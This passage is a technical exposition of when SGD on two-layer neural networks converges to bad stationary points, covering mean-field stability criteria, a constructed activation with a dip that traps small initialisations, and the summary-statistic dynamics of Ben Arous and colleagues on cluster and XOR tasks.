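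Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, derived the same division for finite networks and used it to grow networks. They train a network until the loss stops falling, then compute a "splitting matrix", the counterpart of $H_0$, for each neuron. They split each of the neurons with the most negative eigenvalues into two copies with half the weight each, and move the copies apart along the corresponding eigenvector. If a neuron's splitting matrix is positive definite, no small split lowers the loss, regardless of the number of copies.

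*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) examines what such copying does to a local minimum with nonzero loss, for networks with a smooth activation and the square loss on a fixed training set. Replacing a neuron with copies that split its output weight leaves the network's output unchanged, so the wider network is also stationary. If the counterpart of $H_0$ is positive definite and every copy has a positive share of the weight, the wider network is also at a local minimum. If this matrix has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the wider network is at a saddle, whatever the shares. Therefore, if every neuron's matrix is positive definite at a bad minimum, copying neurons with positive shares creates no nearby points with lower loss.

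### Where training cannot settle

If $H_0$ has a negative eigenvalue, spreading out lowers the risk, and one would expect training to leave. Theorem 7 of Mei and colleagues makes this precise for stationary densities

$$\rho_*=p_*\delta_{\theta_*}+(1-p_*)\tilde\rho,\qquad 0<p_*\le1,$$

in which a share $p_*$ of the neurons is at $\theta_*$ and the others have some density $\tilde\rho$. $H_0$ is now the Hessian of $\Psi(\theta;\rho_*)$ at $\theta_*$. In addition to the smoothness required by Theorem 6, the theorem has three assumptions:

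- $H_0$ has at least one negative eigenvalue and no zero eigenvalue.
- The other neurons all lie where $\Psi(\theta;\rho_*)$ is lower than at $\theta_*$. If $p_*=1$, there are no others and this holds automatically.
- For every small $\eta>0$, the region where $\Psi$ is at least $\eta$ below its value at $\theta_*$ has a compact boundary, which in particular does not run off to infinity.

If the starting density is bounded, so that it contains no spikes, $\rho_t$ cannot converge to $\rho_*$.

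The proof assumes convergence and derives a contradiction. If the density converged to $\rho_*$, the share of neurons in a small ball around $\theta_*$ would have to stay close to $p_*$ from some time on. Mei and colleagues pair neurons in this ball that differ only along the direction of most negative curvature. The two neurons in a pair move apart exponentially fast, so after a limited time at least one of them has left a larger ball around $\theta_*$. By counting pairs, they find that at least $p_*/3$ of all neurons leave and never return to the small ball. The other assumptions prevent other neurons from replacing them. Near $\rho_*$ the surface barely changes, and neurons that are already well below the level of $\theta_*$ cannot climb back up. The share at $\theta_*$ therefore falls too far below $p_*$ for the density to converge to $\rho_*$.

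The starting density must be bounded because, in the task with inputs A and B, identical neurons stay together and converge to the unstable point. A bounded density puts no mass on such exceptional starting points, and it stays bounded for any finite time. Random initial weights therefore not only let neurons become different but also let the network leave points that would trap identical neurons.

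Unstable sets of stationary points can still attract SGD from some initializations, as they do in the XOR task of Ben Arous and colleagues. Theorem 7 covers only particular densities with a spike, so it does not imply that SGD avoids every unstable stationary point.

*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) gives a different criterion for escape, which holds for finitely many neurons as well as in the limit. Under the paper's assumptions, each non-optimal stationary density has an associated set of weights. If training comes close to the density while some neurons have weights in that set, it must later move away. The criterion does not rule out a later return, and it applies only if neurons reach the set.

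### The same test under cross-entropy

*A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) extends these criteria to cross-entropy loss and a different kind of network. The moving particles in its model are attention heads, components of a language model that combine information from different positions in a text. The model has a single attention layer and none of the other trainable parts of a full language model. Its output is an average over heads, just as $f(x)$ is an average over neurons. The same two conditions separate stationary from optimal densities, but a function that weights a head's output by the error in the predicted probabilities replaces $\Psi$.

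For a point mass, Huan and Yuan prove that a positive definite $H_0$ again gives exponential convergence from nearby if the step-size schedule stays above some positive level. They also define a "translation Hessian", the counterpart of $H_1$, which equals $H_0$ plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. If the translation Hessian has a negative direction, the point mass is unstable, because a crowd that shifts slightly in that direction starts to move away. Neither result covers the case where $H_0$ has a negative direction and the translation Hessian has none, as in the task with inputs A and B. Theorem 7 covers much of this case for the square loss, but they prove no such result for cross-entropy.

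Huan and Yuan remark that their approach also suits densities on finitely many points, but their theorems on $H_0$ and the translation Hessian cover only one point. Their general stability theorem does not cover several points either. It requires that, however one pairs the particles of a nearby density with those of the stationary one, the difference in slopes pulls the pairs together at a rate that grows with their distance. This fails even when the nearby density is the stationary density itself, because particles at two different points of its support can be paired, and their slopes are both zero while the distance between them is not. A criterion for several points would have to restrict the pairings. Extending the one-point result to two-layer classifiers looks easier, since its proof relies mainly on smoothness and on the convexity of cross-entropy in the network's output, but Huan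 and Yuan state the result only for attention heads.

### What the theorems leave undecided

If the smallest eigenvalue of $H_0$ is zero, neither theorem of Mei and colleagues applies, and the outcome depends on higher-order terms. This happens at every point mass with zero risk. In the example with two peaks, neurons that start together near $\theta=1$ converge to it, but their distance from it shrinks only like $1/\sqrt t$, because the slope shrinks along with the error. Ding and colleagues have the same difficulty at finite width. When the counterpart of $H_0$ has zero eigenvalues, they can still identify saddles for some ways of sharing the output weight, but their classification is no longer complete.

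Spread-out densities are harder still, and they arise naturally in symmetric tasks. For the two Gaussian clouds, if a point mass at some $w_*\neq0$ is stationary, so is every rotated copy of it. Shifting all neurons along the rotation meets no restoring force, so $H_1$ is zero in that direction, and $H_0=H_1-C$ is negative there unless the rotation leaves the neuron's outputs unchanged. The neurons therefore tend to spread over a sphere, a case Theorem 6 does not cover. The reduced equation for the lengths avoids this problem because it has the same form as the full equation but represents a whole sphere as a single point $r$. The theorem can then help design a failure, although it covers only disturbances that preserve the spherical symmetry.

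Two later papers give further results for general densities. *Hessian-guided Perturbed Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Escaping Saddle Points* (2025) splits the second-order change in the energy into two operators, much like $H_0$ and $C$, and shows that local stability follows if the first has no negative direction. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (2026) studies a model that combines attention with a perceptron layer and finds that its stable stationary states must consist of separate points, even when the particles repel each other. If two-layer classifiers behaved similarly, criteria for points would cover most of the important cases, but the spheres in the two-cloud task suggest they may not. Mei and colleagues prove a weaker result for optimal densities. If $V$ and $U$ are analytic, then either $\Psi$ is constant or the density occupies a set of zero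 volume, which can be a sphere as well as a few points.

The theorems also give little information about the size of a basin of attraction. Theorem 6 guarantees that some $r_0$ exists but gives no useful value for it, and the real basin may be far larger. In the example with two peaks, the basin includes every starting point where all neurons are to the left of the dip.

The theorem also has to require *every* neuron to be close. In the same example, if even 1% of the neurons start on the right, they stay there and the density does not converge to the point mass at $\theta=-1$. A Gaussian density has some mass at every distance, and it still does at any finite time because the neurons' speed is bounded. In the limit of infinite width, a Gaussian start therefore never meets the theorem's condition, although a finite sample of neurons may. To find out where a given start leads, one has to follow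 the distributional dynamics from there.

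## A failure built to order: two Gaussians and an activation with a dip

To construct a failure, Mei and colleagues used the stability test in reverse. They chose a bad network, then looked for an activation that would make it an attractor for SGD. They kept the task of separating two Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different spreads, and changed only the activation. SGD now ends at a classifier no better than chance when the starting weights are small, but finds a good one when they are four times as large.

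### Choosing the activation

The intended bad network has all its weights at zero. Each neuron outputs $\sigma(0)$ for every input, so the network puts all inputs in the same class and gets half of them wrong.

On this task the all-zero state is stationary for any smooth activation. At $w=0$ the network's output is constant, so the gradient of $\Psi$ there is a combination of the average inputs of the two classes, and both averages are zero. Making the state stable as well requires a positive definite $H_0$, by Theorem 6.

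To compute $H_0$, take a neuron with a short weight vector $w$ of length $r$ while all the others stay at zero. Its projection $\langle w,x\rangle$ is normal with standard deviation $(1\pm\Delta)r$, so its mean output in each class is

$$q\bigl((1\pm\Delta)r\bigr)\approx\sigma(0)+\tfrac12\sigma''(0)(1\pm\Delta)^2r^2.$$

The linear term vanishes because the projection is positive as often as it is negative. The label term $V(w)$ is half the difference between the two mean outputs, narrow class minus wide class. The pair term $U(w,0)$ is $\sigma(0)$ times their average. Together they give

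$$\Psi(w;\delta_0)\approx\text{const}+\frac{r^2}{4}\,\sigma''(0)\Bigl\{(1-\Delta)^2-(1+\Delta)^2+\sigma(0)\bigl[(1-\Delta)^2+(1+\Delta)^2\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The surface is a bowl around zero if the coefficient of $r^2$ is positive, and this is the inequality that Mei and colleagues state. Multiplying out the squares makes it easier to read:

$$\sigma''(0)\,\bigl[\sigma(0)(1+\Delta^2)-2\Delta\bigr]>0.$$

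The activation in Mei and colleagues' earlier experiments had $\sigma(0)=-2.5$, which makes the bracket negative for every $\Delta$. At $\Delta=0.5$ it is $-4.125$. The activation therefore has to curve downwards at zero. Any $\sigma(0)$ below 0.8 would make the bracket negative at $\Delta=0.5$, but they also wanted a solution with almost no risk to survive, so they changed the old activation as little as possible and kept $\sigma(0)=-2.5$.

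With all weights at zero, the network outputs $-2.5$, while the correct outputs are $+1$ for the wide class and $-1$ for the narrow one. The output is too low for both classes, so raising it reduces the risk. If the activation curves downwards at zero, growing a neuron's weights slightly lowers its mean output in both classes, which increases the risk. Growth reduces the risk only once the weights are long enough for the projections to get past the downward stretch.

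The new activation consists of straight pieces:

- $\sigma(t)=-2.5$ for $t\le0$.
- It falls from $-2.5$ at $t=0$ to $-4$ at $t=0.5$.
- It rises from $-4$ at $t=0.5$ to $7.5$ at $t=1.5$.
- $\sigma(t)=7.5$ for $t\ge1.5$.

The new activation replaces the last part of the old one's flat stretch with a dip 1.5 units deep, then rises slightly more steeply. The dip puts it outside the convergence theorem that Mei and colleagues prove for this task, which assumes that the activation never decreases.

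### The corner at zero

Strictly speaking, the inequality does not apply to this activation. Theorem 6 assumes smoothness, but the slope jumps from $0$ to $-3$ at $t=0$, so $\sigma''(0)$ does not exist. Mei and colleagues use the theorem to guide the design and do not analyze the corner further. However, SGD's behavior near zero is easy to check directly.

When one neuron has a very short weight vector $w$ and all the others are at zero, the network outputs $-2.5$. The error $y-f(x)$ is $3.5$ for an input from the wide class and $1.5$ for one from the narrow class. If the projection $\langle w,x\rangle$ is negative, the activation is flat and the neuron does not move. If it is positive, the slope is $-3$, and a step of size $s$ reduces the projection by moving $w$ by $2s\cdot3.5\cdot(-3)\,x=-21s\,x$ for the wide class or by $-9s\,x$ for the narrow one.

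To get the average effect on the length of $w$, we need the component of $x$ along $w$, counted as zero whenever it is negative. Its mean is $(1\pm\Delta)/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is 0.598 for the wide class and 0.199 for the narrow one. Each class supplies half of the examples, so the length changes on average by

$$-s\,\bigl(\tfrac12\cdot21\cdot0.598+\tfrac12\cdot9\cdot0.199\bigr)\approx-7.18\,s$$

per step. The pull is inward, and nothing in this calculation requires a large $d$.

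The pull also has the same strength however short $w$ is, because the surface is a cone, equally steep all the way to the tip. In the limiting dynamics, the neurons therefore reach zero in a finite time. A smooth activation would give a bowl that flattens out towards the bottom, and the neurons would slow down as they approached. In actual SGD, the neurons jitter around the tip of the cone, because a single example moves a tiny weight vector as far as a longer one. The jitter shrinks with the step size.

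Theorem 6 would apply if the corner were rounded off. For example, when the slope changes gradually from $0$ to $-3$ over an interval of width 0.1 centred on zero, $\sigma''(0)=-30$ and $H_0$ is about 125 times the identity matrix. The failure therefore does not depend on the corner.

For large $d$ we can also say something that the theorem leaves open, namely how big the basin of attraction is at least. Write $m_+$ and $m_-$ for the network's mean output in the wide and the narrow class. In the reduced equation for the lengths, the slope of the surface at length $r$ is

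$$\partial_r\psi=\tfrac12(m_+-1)\cdot1.5\,q'(1.5r)+\tfrac12(m_-+1)\cdot0.5\,q'(0.5r).$$

For this activation,

$$q'(s)=-3\,\varphi(0)+14.5\,\varphi(0.5/s)-11.5\,\varphi(1.5/s),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This is negative for all $s$ below about 0.282. Suppose every weight vector is shorter than $0.282/1.5\approx0.188$. Then both values of $q'$ are negative for every neuron. The mean outputs $m_+$ and $m_-$ are at most $-2.5$, so both factors in front are negative as well, and the slope is positive. Every neuron moves inward, however the lengths of the others are distributed, and so all of them stay below 0.188 and keep shrinking. Any start with all lengths below 0.188 therefore ends in collapse.

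### Two runs

Mei and colleagues tested the design with $\Delta=0.5$, $d=320$ and $N=800$. They trained one network from weights with $\kappa=0.1$ and one from weights with $\kappa=0.4$, for up to 10 million steps, with a step size of $10^{-5}k^{-1/4}$ at step $k$. They measured the risk and the misclassification rate on 10,000 random examples. They computed the prediction from the reduced equation, as they had with the old activation.

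In the run with $\kappa=0.1$, the average length fell to almost zero, the risk stayed very high and the misclassification rate settled at 0.5. In the run with $\kappa=0.4$, the weights grew, the risk became small and the network classified well. The reduced equation closely matched the risk and average length in both runs.

The random draw of the weights can hardly affect the outcome here, so even one run per scale is informative. The length of a starting vector has a standard deviation of about $\kappa/\sqrt{2d}$, which is 0.004 for the small start and 0.016 for the large one. At $\kappa=0.1$, the limit of 0.188 is 22 standard deviations above the typical length, so none of the 800 neurons starts near it. The far tail of the Gaussian, which matters at infinite width, makes no practical difference with 800 neurons.

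### The barrier between the two starts

Because the starting lengths are so similar, a single number describes the network well at first. If every weight vector has length $r$ and $d$ is large, the risk is

$$R(r)=\tfrac12\bigl(1-q(1.5r)\bigr)^2+\tfrac12\bigl(1+q(0.5r)\bigr)^2.$$

Since the activation consists of straight pieces, $q$ has an explicit formula:

$$q(s)=-2.5-3s\,\varphi(0)+14.5\,s\,L(0.5/s)-11.5\,s\,L(1.5/s),\qquad L(z)=\varphi(z)-z\,\Pr(G>z),$$

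with $G$ a standard normal variable. This gives the following values.

| Common length $r$ | Output, wide class (target $+1$) | Output, narrow class (target $-1$) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.50 | −2.50 | 7.25 |
| 0.1 | −2.68 | −2.56 | 7.99 |
| 0.2 | −2.77 | −2.62 | 8.43 |
| 0.4 | −2.25 | −2.73 | 6.77 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −2.50 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 1.06 | −1.17 | 0.015 |

The risk rises from 7.25 at zero to a maximum of about 8.43 near $r=0.196$, then falls almost to zero. The curve has two valleys, like the earlier one, but here the bad valley ends in a sharp point at $r=0$. A step of size $s_k$ changes the common length by about $-s_kR'(r)$, so the length shrinks to the collapsed state in the network that starts at 0.1 and grows in the one that starts at 0.4.

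The two starts differ in how much of the activation the inputs reach. At length 0.1, the projections of the wide class have a standard deviation of 0.15. Only about one in 2,300 exceeds 0.5, where the activation starts to rise, so almost no inputs get past the downward stretch. At length 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.6 and about 20% of the wide-class projections exceed 0.5. The slope there is 11.5, against $-3$ in the dip, so this fifth of the examples outweighs the others. The narrow class still falls in the dip at this length, and its output gets worse for a while, but the gain in the wide class is much larger.

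The second run cannot collapse. The limiting dynamics never raise the risk, and the run starts at $r=0.4$ with a risk of 6.77, below the collapsed state's 7.25. Collapse is also impossible from any common starting length between about 0.36 and the good valley, for the same reason.

Montanari (2018), in *One lecture on two-layer neural networks*, introduces the same two runs as an example in which SGD fails unless it starts close to a global optimum. I wouldn't call the successful start close; it only needs to be on the right side of the barrier. At length 0.4, its risk is only slightly below that of the collapsed network, and its weights have to grow about fivefold. Among networks whose weights share a common length, the best has length about 2.1 and risk about 0.008, and for infinite $d$ a mixture of lengths reduces the risk to zero.

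The two runs also take very different amounts of time. If we add up the step sizes along the curve, the network that starts at 0.1 should reach zero after about 10,000 steps, and the one that starts at 0.4 should need about half a million just to reach length 1.5. After 10,000 steps, the failing run would have converged while the successful run would still be far from done.

With the old activation, the same small initial weights would produce a plateau. At length 0.1, its mean output changes only slightly with the length, but in the right direction, so the weights grow by about $0.08\,s_k$ per step, whereas with the dip they shrink by about $7.4\,s_k$ per step.

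For starting scales in between, the calculation puts the border at about $\kappa=0.196$. The outcome near this value should be less clean than on either side. The surface $\psi$ has a sharp ridge there, so neurons just below it move inward and neurons just above it move outward, and the group splits. The neurons that fall to zero may not be lost for good, because the pull on them depends on the rest of the network. At $r=0$ the slope is

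$$\partial_r\psi=0.299\,\bigl[3(1-m_+)-(1+m_-)\bigr].$$

In the fully collapsed network, the bracket is 12. It shrinks as the other neurons learn and reaches zero when both outputs are correct. If the output for the wide class overshoots its target by enough, the bracket turns negative and neurons near zero start to grow. Each neuron in the collapsed network therefore stays at zero because the others are also at zero. Mei and colleagues report no runs at such intermediate scales, so this part of the prediction remains untested.

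### Worse than no answer

The collapsed network has a risk of 7.25, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero, although the two are equally useless as classifiers. A constant output $c$ gives a risk of $\tfrac12(1-c)^2+\tfrac12(1+c)^2=1+c^2$, and here $c=-2.5$.

An ordinary network would remove most of this excess at once by changing an offset or shrinking its output weights. This one can adjust only the vectors $w_i$, which cannot bring the output closer to zero without first going through the dip. The starting networks have the same problem, since the successful run also begins with a risk well above 1.

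The height of the risk is therefore a poor measure of how badly the network classifies. Adding a fixed $2.5$ to the collapsed network's output would lower its risk from 7.25 to 1, but the network would still be unable to tell the classes apart. The misclassification rate of 0.5 is better evidence of failure. Trainable output weights would correct the constant offset, and under suitable conditions they also help rule out bad resting points altogether.

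### Is the example too artificial?

Mei and colleagues say that their examples are not realistic. They chose very simple data so that they could do the calculations, and activations that illustrate interesting behaviour but are not necessarily the best for the task. A sceptic could add that the failure is no surprise, because the example was built to produce it. How much this matters depends on which of these choices are essential to the failure.

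The failure does not require a deep dip, though a shallower one makes the basin smaller. Suppose the activation fell only to $-2.6$ at $t=0.5$, a dip of 0.1 instead of 1.5, before rising to 7.5. The pull at zero would be fifteen times weaker but still inward, and by the same argument as before, every start with all lengths below about 0.119 would collapse. The start with $\kappa=0.1$ would still fail, only more slowly. In the limiting equation, any downward corner at zero is enough as long as $\sigma(0)$ is below $\Delta$.

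Activations with a dip are not exotic either. Wu (2022), in *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions*, points out that two of the most popular activations are not monotone. The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), used in the language models BERT and GPT-2, is $t\,\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The sigmoid-weighted linear unit (SiLU), a form of Swish, is $t/(1+e^{-t})$. Both dip slightly below zero for negative $t$ and then rise.

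However, their dips would not create this trap. The inputs in each class are symmetric around zero, so a neuron's mean output depends only on the average of $\sigma(t)$ and $\sigma(-t)$. For GELU this average is $t\,(\Phi(t)-\tfrac12)$, which is zero at $t=0$ and rises in both directions because the rise on the right outweighs the dip on the left. The designed activation is flat on the other side, so nothing offsets the dip. The inequality also shows that the all-zero state is unstable for GELU, since $\sigma(0)=0$ and $\sigma''(0)\approx0.8$ make the left-hand side negative at $\Delta=0.5$. The comparison is only partial, because a GELU network without output weights could not solve the task. Its mean output is never negative, and the narrow class requires $-1$.

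Wu's theorems concern an easier problem, in which one neuron learns from labels produced by another neuron with the same activation. The inputs must be sufficiently spread out, and the activation must increase for positive $t$, with a rising part that dominates the falling part. Gradient descent from small random weights then finds the correct neuron with a probability of at least nearly one half, and the distance to it shrinks exponentially. GELU and SiLU satisfy these conditions for Gaussian inputs. The activation of Mei and colleagues does not, because it decreases as $t$ goes from 0 to 0.5.

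For Gaussian inputs, and under further conditions on the activation, Wu also proves convergence from a start at exactly zero, where the designed example gets stuck. In Wu's problem the labels are correlated with the inputs along one direction, so the gradient at zero points towards the correct weights. With two concentric clouds, no direction is better than any other, so the gradient at zero vanishes. The lack of a linear signal can cause failure in Wu's setting too. If the activation has no linear part, meaning $\mathbb{E}[G\sigma(G)]=0$, there is a counterexample in which gradient descent on weight vectors of length 1 converges to a bad local minimum with probability close to one half.

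But a linear part does not prevent failure by itself. The designed activation has a large one, since $\mathbb{E}[G\sigma(G)]\approx2.2$. The outcome depends on the part of the activation that the inputs reach from the starting weights. The activation's average slope is about $+2.2$ over projections with a standard deviation of 1, but about $-1.5$ when the standard deviation is 0.15, as it is for the wide class at $\kappa=0.1$.

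The least realistic features are therefore the missing output weights and offsets, together with the small initialisation. For inputs of unit variance, common initialisation schemes correspond to $\kappa=1$ or somewhat more, far above the barrier at 0.196, so someone who trained this network with default settings would probably never see it fail.

The objection is weaker against how Mei and colleagues use the example. They wanted to show that a wide network can have a bad resting point that attracts SGD, and that the distributional dynamics predicts when it does. An artificial case serves this purpose as well as a natural one. However, the example is an easy test of prediction. They knew where the bad resting point was because they had put it there, and they chose two initializations far from the border between the basins, so chance played no part in the outcome.

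## Failure decided by the random draw of the initial weights

In the designed example, whether SGD fails depends on the scale of the initial weights and hardly on the particular draw, but in a network with two or four neurons, the draw can determine whether it fails. Ben Arous and colleagues analyse such networks on two tasks with high-dimensional inputs. With the same data distribution, step size and starting scale, SGD succeeds from some draws and fails from others, and they calculate how often each happens.

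### Seven numbers instead of a thousand weights

Their limit complements the mean-field limit: the width $N$ stays fixed and the input dimension $d$ grows. In the simpler task, the label $y$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Inputs of class 1 scatter around a unit vector $\mu$ and inputs of class 0 around $-\mu$, with independent normal noise of variance $1/\lambda$ in every coordinate. A large $\lambda$ therefore means tight clusters. The network has two ReLU neurons and no offsets,

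$$f(x)=a_1\,\sigma(\langle w_1,x\rangle)+a_2\,\sigma(\langle w_2,x\rangle),$$

and one-pass SGD trains both layers. The loss is cross-entropy plus the penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}(a_1^2+a_2^2+\|w_1\|^2+\|w_2\|^2)$. The task doesn't even need hidden neurons, since the plane through the origin perpendicular to $\mu$ is the best possible boundary, and a linear classifier can represent it.

At $d=500$ this network has 1,002 weights, but an input affects its output only through the two projections $\langle w_1,x\rangle$ and $\langle w_2,x\rangle$. Let $m_i=\langle w_i,\mu\rangle$ be the component of $w_i$ along $\mu$, let $w_i^\perp$ be the rest of $w_i$, and let $R_{ij}=\langle w_i^\perp,w_j^\perp\rangle$. Within a class, the projections are jointly normal, with means $\pm m_i$ and covariances $(m_im_j+R_{ij})/\lambda$. The distribution of the loss therefore depends on the weights only through seven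 numbers:

$$a_1,\quad a_2,\quad m_1,\quad m_2,\quad R_{11},\quad R_{12},\quad R_{22}.$$

These are the *summary statistics* of the task. With a step size $\delta$ of order $1/d$, one step barely changes them, but about $d$ steps change them by order one. The random scatter of the steps adds up to only about $1/\sqrt d$ over those steps, so it disappears as $d$ grows.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. Take any fixed list of statistics $u$, and suppose that the average change per step, divided by $\delta$, tends to a function $h(u)$ of the statistics alone, and that the variance that accumulates per unit of time tends to $\Sigma(u)$. Under some regularity conditions, the path of the statistics, with time measured as $t=k\delta$ after $k$ steps, then converges to the solution of

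$$du=h(u)\,dt+\Sigma(u)^{1/2}\,dB,$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion. They call this equation the *effective dynamics*. For the seven statistics $\Sigma$ is zero, which leaves an ordinary differential equation. (Steps of order $1/d$ also add a correction to the equations for $R_{ij}$, but it vanishes for tight clusters.) The noise need not be Gaussian either: *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) derives the same limiting equations for mixtures with other noise distributions.

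In the limit of large $d$, the only randomness left is in the starting point. The initial values of $m_1$ and $m_2$ are about $1/\sqrt d$, so they tend to zero as $d$ grows. The initial output weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ are two draws from a standard normal distribution, and they remain random however large $d$ is.

### Two clusters and two signs

At a fixed noise level, the equations contain Gaussian integrals that are hard to analyse. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore let $d$ grow first and then $\lambda$, so that the clusters shrink to the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A neuron with $m_i>0$ then outputs $m_i$ at $\mu$ and zero at $-\mu$, while the output of a neuron with $m_i<0$ is nonzero only at $-\mu$.

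Let $e_i$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class on the cluster to which neuron $i$ responds. Under cross-entropy, the size of the correction to the output is exactly this probability. Half of the examples come from that cluster, so the equations become

$$\dot a_i=\tfrac12e_im_i-\alpha a_i,\qquad \dot m_i=\tfrac12e_ia_i-\alpha m_i,\qquad \dot R_{ij}=-2\alpha R_{ij}.$$

The components perpendicular to $\mu$ decay to zero. Adding and subtracting the first two equations shows what happens to the rest:

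$$\frac{d}{dt}(a_i+m_i)=\bigl(\tfrac12e_i-\alpha\bigr)(a_i+m_i),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(a_i-m_i)=-\bigl(\tfrac12e_i+\alpha\bigr)(a_i-m_i).$$

The difference between $a_i$ and $m_i$ shrinks to zero. Their sum may grow or shrink but keeps its initial sign, which is the sign of $a_i$ because $m_i$ starts near zero. A neuron therefore ends up pointing along $\mu$ and responding to class 1 if its output weight starts positive, or pointing along $-\mu$ and responding to class 0 if it starts negative.

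At the start the network's output is close to zero, so $e_i=\frac12$ and the sums grow if $\alpha<\frac14$. (With a stronger penalty all weights shrink to zero.) Growth stops when $e_i=2\alpha$. If the two output weights start with opposite signs, each neuron takes one cluster and grows until $a_i^2=C$, where

$$C=\log\frac{1-2\alpha}{2\alpha}.$$

The network then outputs $C$ at $\mu$ and $-C$ at $-\mu$, which is correct in both cases.

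If the output weights start with the same sign, both neurons learn to respond to the same cluster, with $a_1^2+a_2^2=C$. Neither responds to the other cluster, so the network outputs zero there and gives both classes probability $\frac12$. Ben Arous and colleagues count this half of the data as misclassified. The error on these inputs is as large as it was at the start, but both neurons have slope zero there, so these inputs don't correct their weights.

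Two independent normal draws have the same sign with probability $\frac12$, so SGD fails from half of all starts. The stationary points for $\alpha=0.1$ are as follows, where the loss includes the penalty.

| Output weights $(a_1,a_2)$, with $m_i=a_i$ | Loss | Formal status | Share of random starts that end there |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0.693 | unstable | 0 |
| Two quarter-circles: equal signs, $a_1^2+a_2^2=1.386$ | 0.597 | unstable | 1/2 |
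| $(1.18,-1.18)$ and $(-1.18,1.18)$ | 0.500 | stable | 1/2 |

The proof covers only the low-noise limit, so Ben Arous and colleagues used simulations to check the prediction at finite noise. They ran SGD 500 times at $d=500$ and $\alpha=0.1$ for several values of $\lambda$, with 50,000 steps per run. The final values of $(m_1,m_2)$ were arranged as predicted and moved closer to the predicted values as $\lambda$ grew. The share of runs in which $m_1$ and $m_2$ had opposite signs matched the predicted half. With 500 runs, chance alone would shift this share by about two percentage points, so the simulations could detect fairly small departures from one half.

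### An unstable set that attracts

The table lists the quarter-circles as unstable, although half of all starts end there. Ben Arous and colleagues call a set of fixed points stable if every start close to it converges to some point of the set, and unstable otherwise. The quarter-circles are unstable by this definition only because some starts near their ends do not converge to any point on them.

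At either end of the arc, one neuron has all the weight and the other has none. Suppose we give the empty neuron a tiny output weight of the opposite sign and a matching hidden weight vector. It now responds to the neglected cluster, where the error is $\frac12$, so its weights grow at the rate $\frac14-\alpha$ and the network goes on to become a good classifier. Away from the ends, both neurons have nonzero output weights, and a small perturbation doesn't change the sign of either. The weights then return to the arc, perhaps at a slightly different point. In the low-noise limit, the loss is constant along the arc and rises on either side of it.

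A network with random initial weights does not reach the ends. While both neurons respond to the same cluster, their sums $a_i+m_i$ grow by the same factor, so the ratio of the sums stays constant. The network therefore settles where $a_1/a_2$ has its initial value. It could reach an end only if one output weight started at exactly zero, which has probability zero.

For noiseless clusters, the noise of SGD does not carry the weights along the trough to an end. Ben Arous and colleagues examine this noise by magnifying the neighbourhood of the arc by $\sqrt d$, a scale at which the random term of the effective dynamics no longer vanishes. The matrix of this term has rank one, so a single source of randomness moves $a_1$, $a_2$, $m_1$ and $m_2$ together, in proportion to their sizes, which pushes the weights back and forth across the trough.

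The scaling of ReLU neurons explains why. Suppose all weights of neuron 1 are $c$ times those of neuron 2, for some $c>0$. Then the two neurons respond to the same inputs, and every correction to neuron 1 is $c$ times the correction to neuron 2. The weights therefore keep the ratio $c$ after every step, whichever example is used. On the arc, the two neurons have weights related in this way, so noise cannot give them opposite signs.

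Escape is impossible with noiseless clusters. With noisy clusters, Ben Arous and colleagues say that it takes much longer than the initial convergence, but they don't calculate how long. The simulations are consistent with this, since the failed half had still not escaped after 50,000 steps, and anyone watching such a run would think the network had converged.

Some initial draws lead to failure, but finding the stationary points and keeping only the stable ones would predict success every time, because the stable ones here are the two perfect classifiers. Checking the curvature at single points of the arc doesn't predict the outcome either, because the curvature along the arc is zero, and the criteria for point masses are inconclusive in that case. The reliable method is to follow the equations from the actual starting distribution and see how much of it ends at each set.

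### XOR with four clusters

The second task does need hidden neurons. Class 1 has two clusters, around $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and class 0 has two, around $\nu$ and $-\nu$, where $\nu$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $\mu$. All four clusters are equally likely, and in the plane of $\mu$ and $\nu$ they form the XOR pattern rotated by 45 degrees, so four ReLU neurons are again enough, one for each cluster.

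With four neurons there are 22 summary statistics: four output weights, eight components along $\mu$ and $\nu$, and ten inner products of the remaining parts. But the behaviour of each neuron is simple in the low-noise limit. If its output weight starts positive, SGD pulls it towards the class 1 inputs it responds to and pushes it away from those in class 0. It responds to $\mu$ if its component along $\mu$ starts slightly positive, and to $-\mu$ if that component starts slightly negative. The pull increases the component's magnitude, so the neuron ends up at the cluster it first responded to. A neuron whose output weight starts negative goes to $\nu$ or $-\nu$ in the same way.

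The sign of a neuron's output weight thus determines which class the neuron goes to, and the sign of one tiny component determines which cluster within that class. Both signs are random, and each neuron is equally likely to go to any of the four clusters, independently of the other neurons. The network succeeds if every cluster gets at least one neuron.

Each cluster now contains only a quarter of the examples, so the weights grow only if $\alpha<\frac18$. The neurons at a cluster stop growing when the sum of their $a_i^2$ reaches $\log\frac{1-4\alpha}{4\alpha}$, which is about 0.41 for $\alpha=0.1$. Ben Arous and colleagues find that at width 4 the fixed points form 39 connected sets, of which 24 are stable. These sets can be sorted by how many clusters have a neuron.

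| Clusters with a neuron | Connected sets | Formal status | Probability from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unstable | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | unstable | 1/64 |
| 2 | 6 | unstable | 21/64 |
| 3 | 4 | unstable | 36/64 |
| 4 | 24 | stable | 6/64 |

The last row has so many sets because all four neurons are needed, one for each cluster. Each of the $4!=24$ ways of assigning neurons to clusters is an isolated point. If only three clusters have neurons, one neuron is spare. An assignment can then change continuously into another as one neuron shrinks to zero and another takes over its cluster, so all assignments to the same three clusters are connected.

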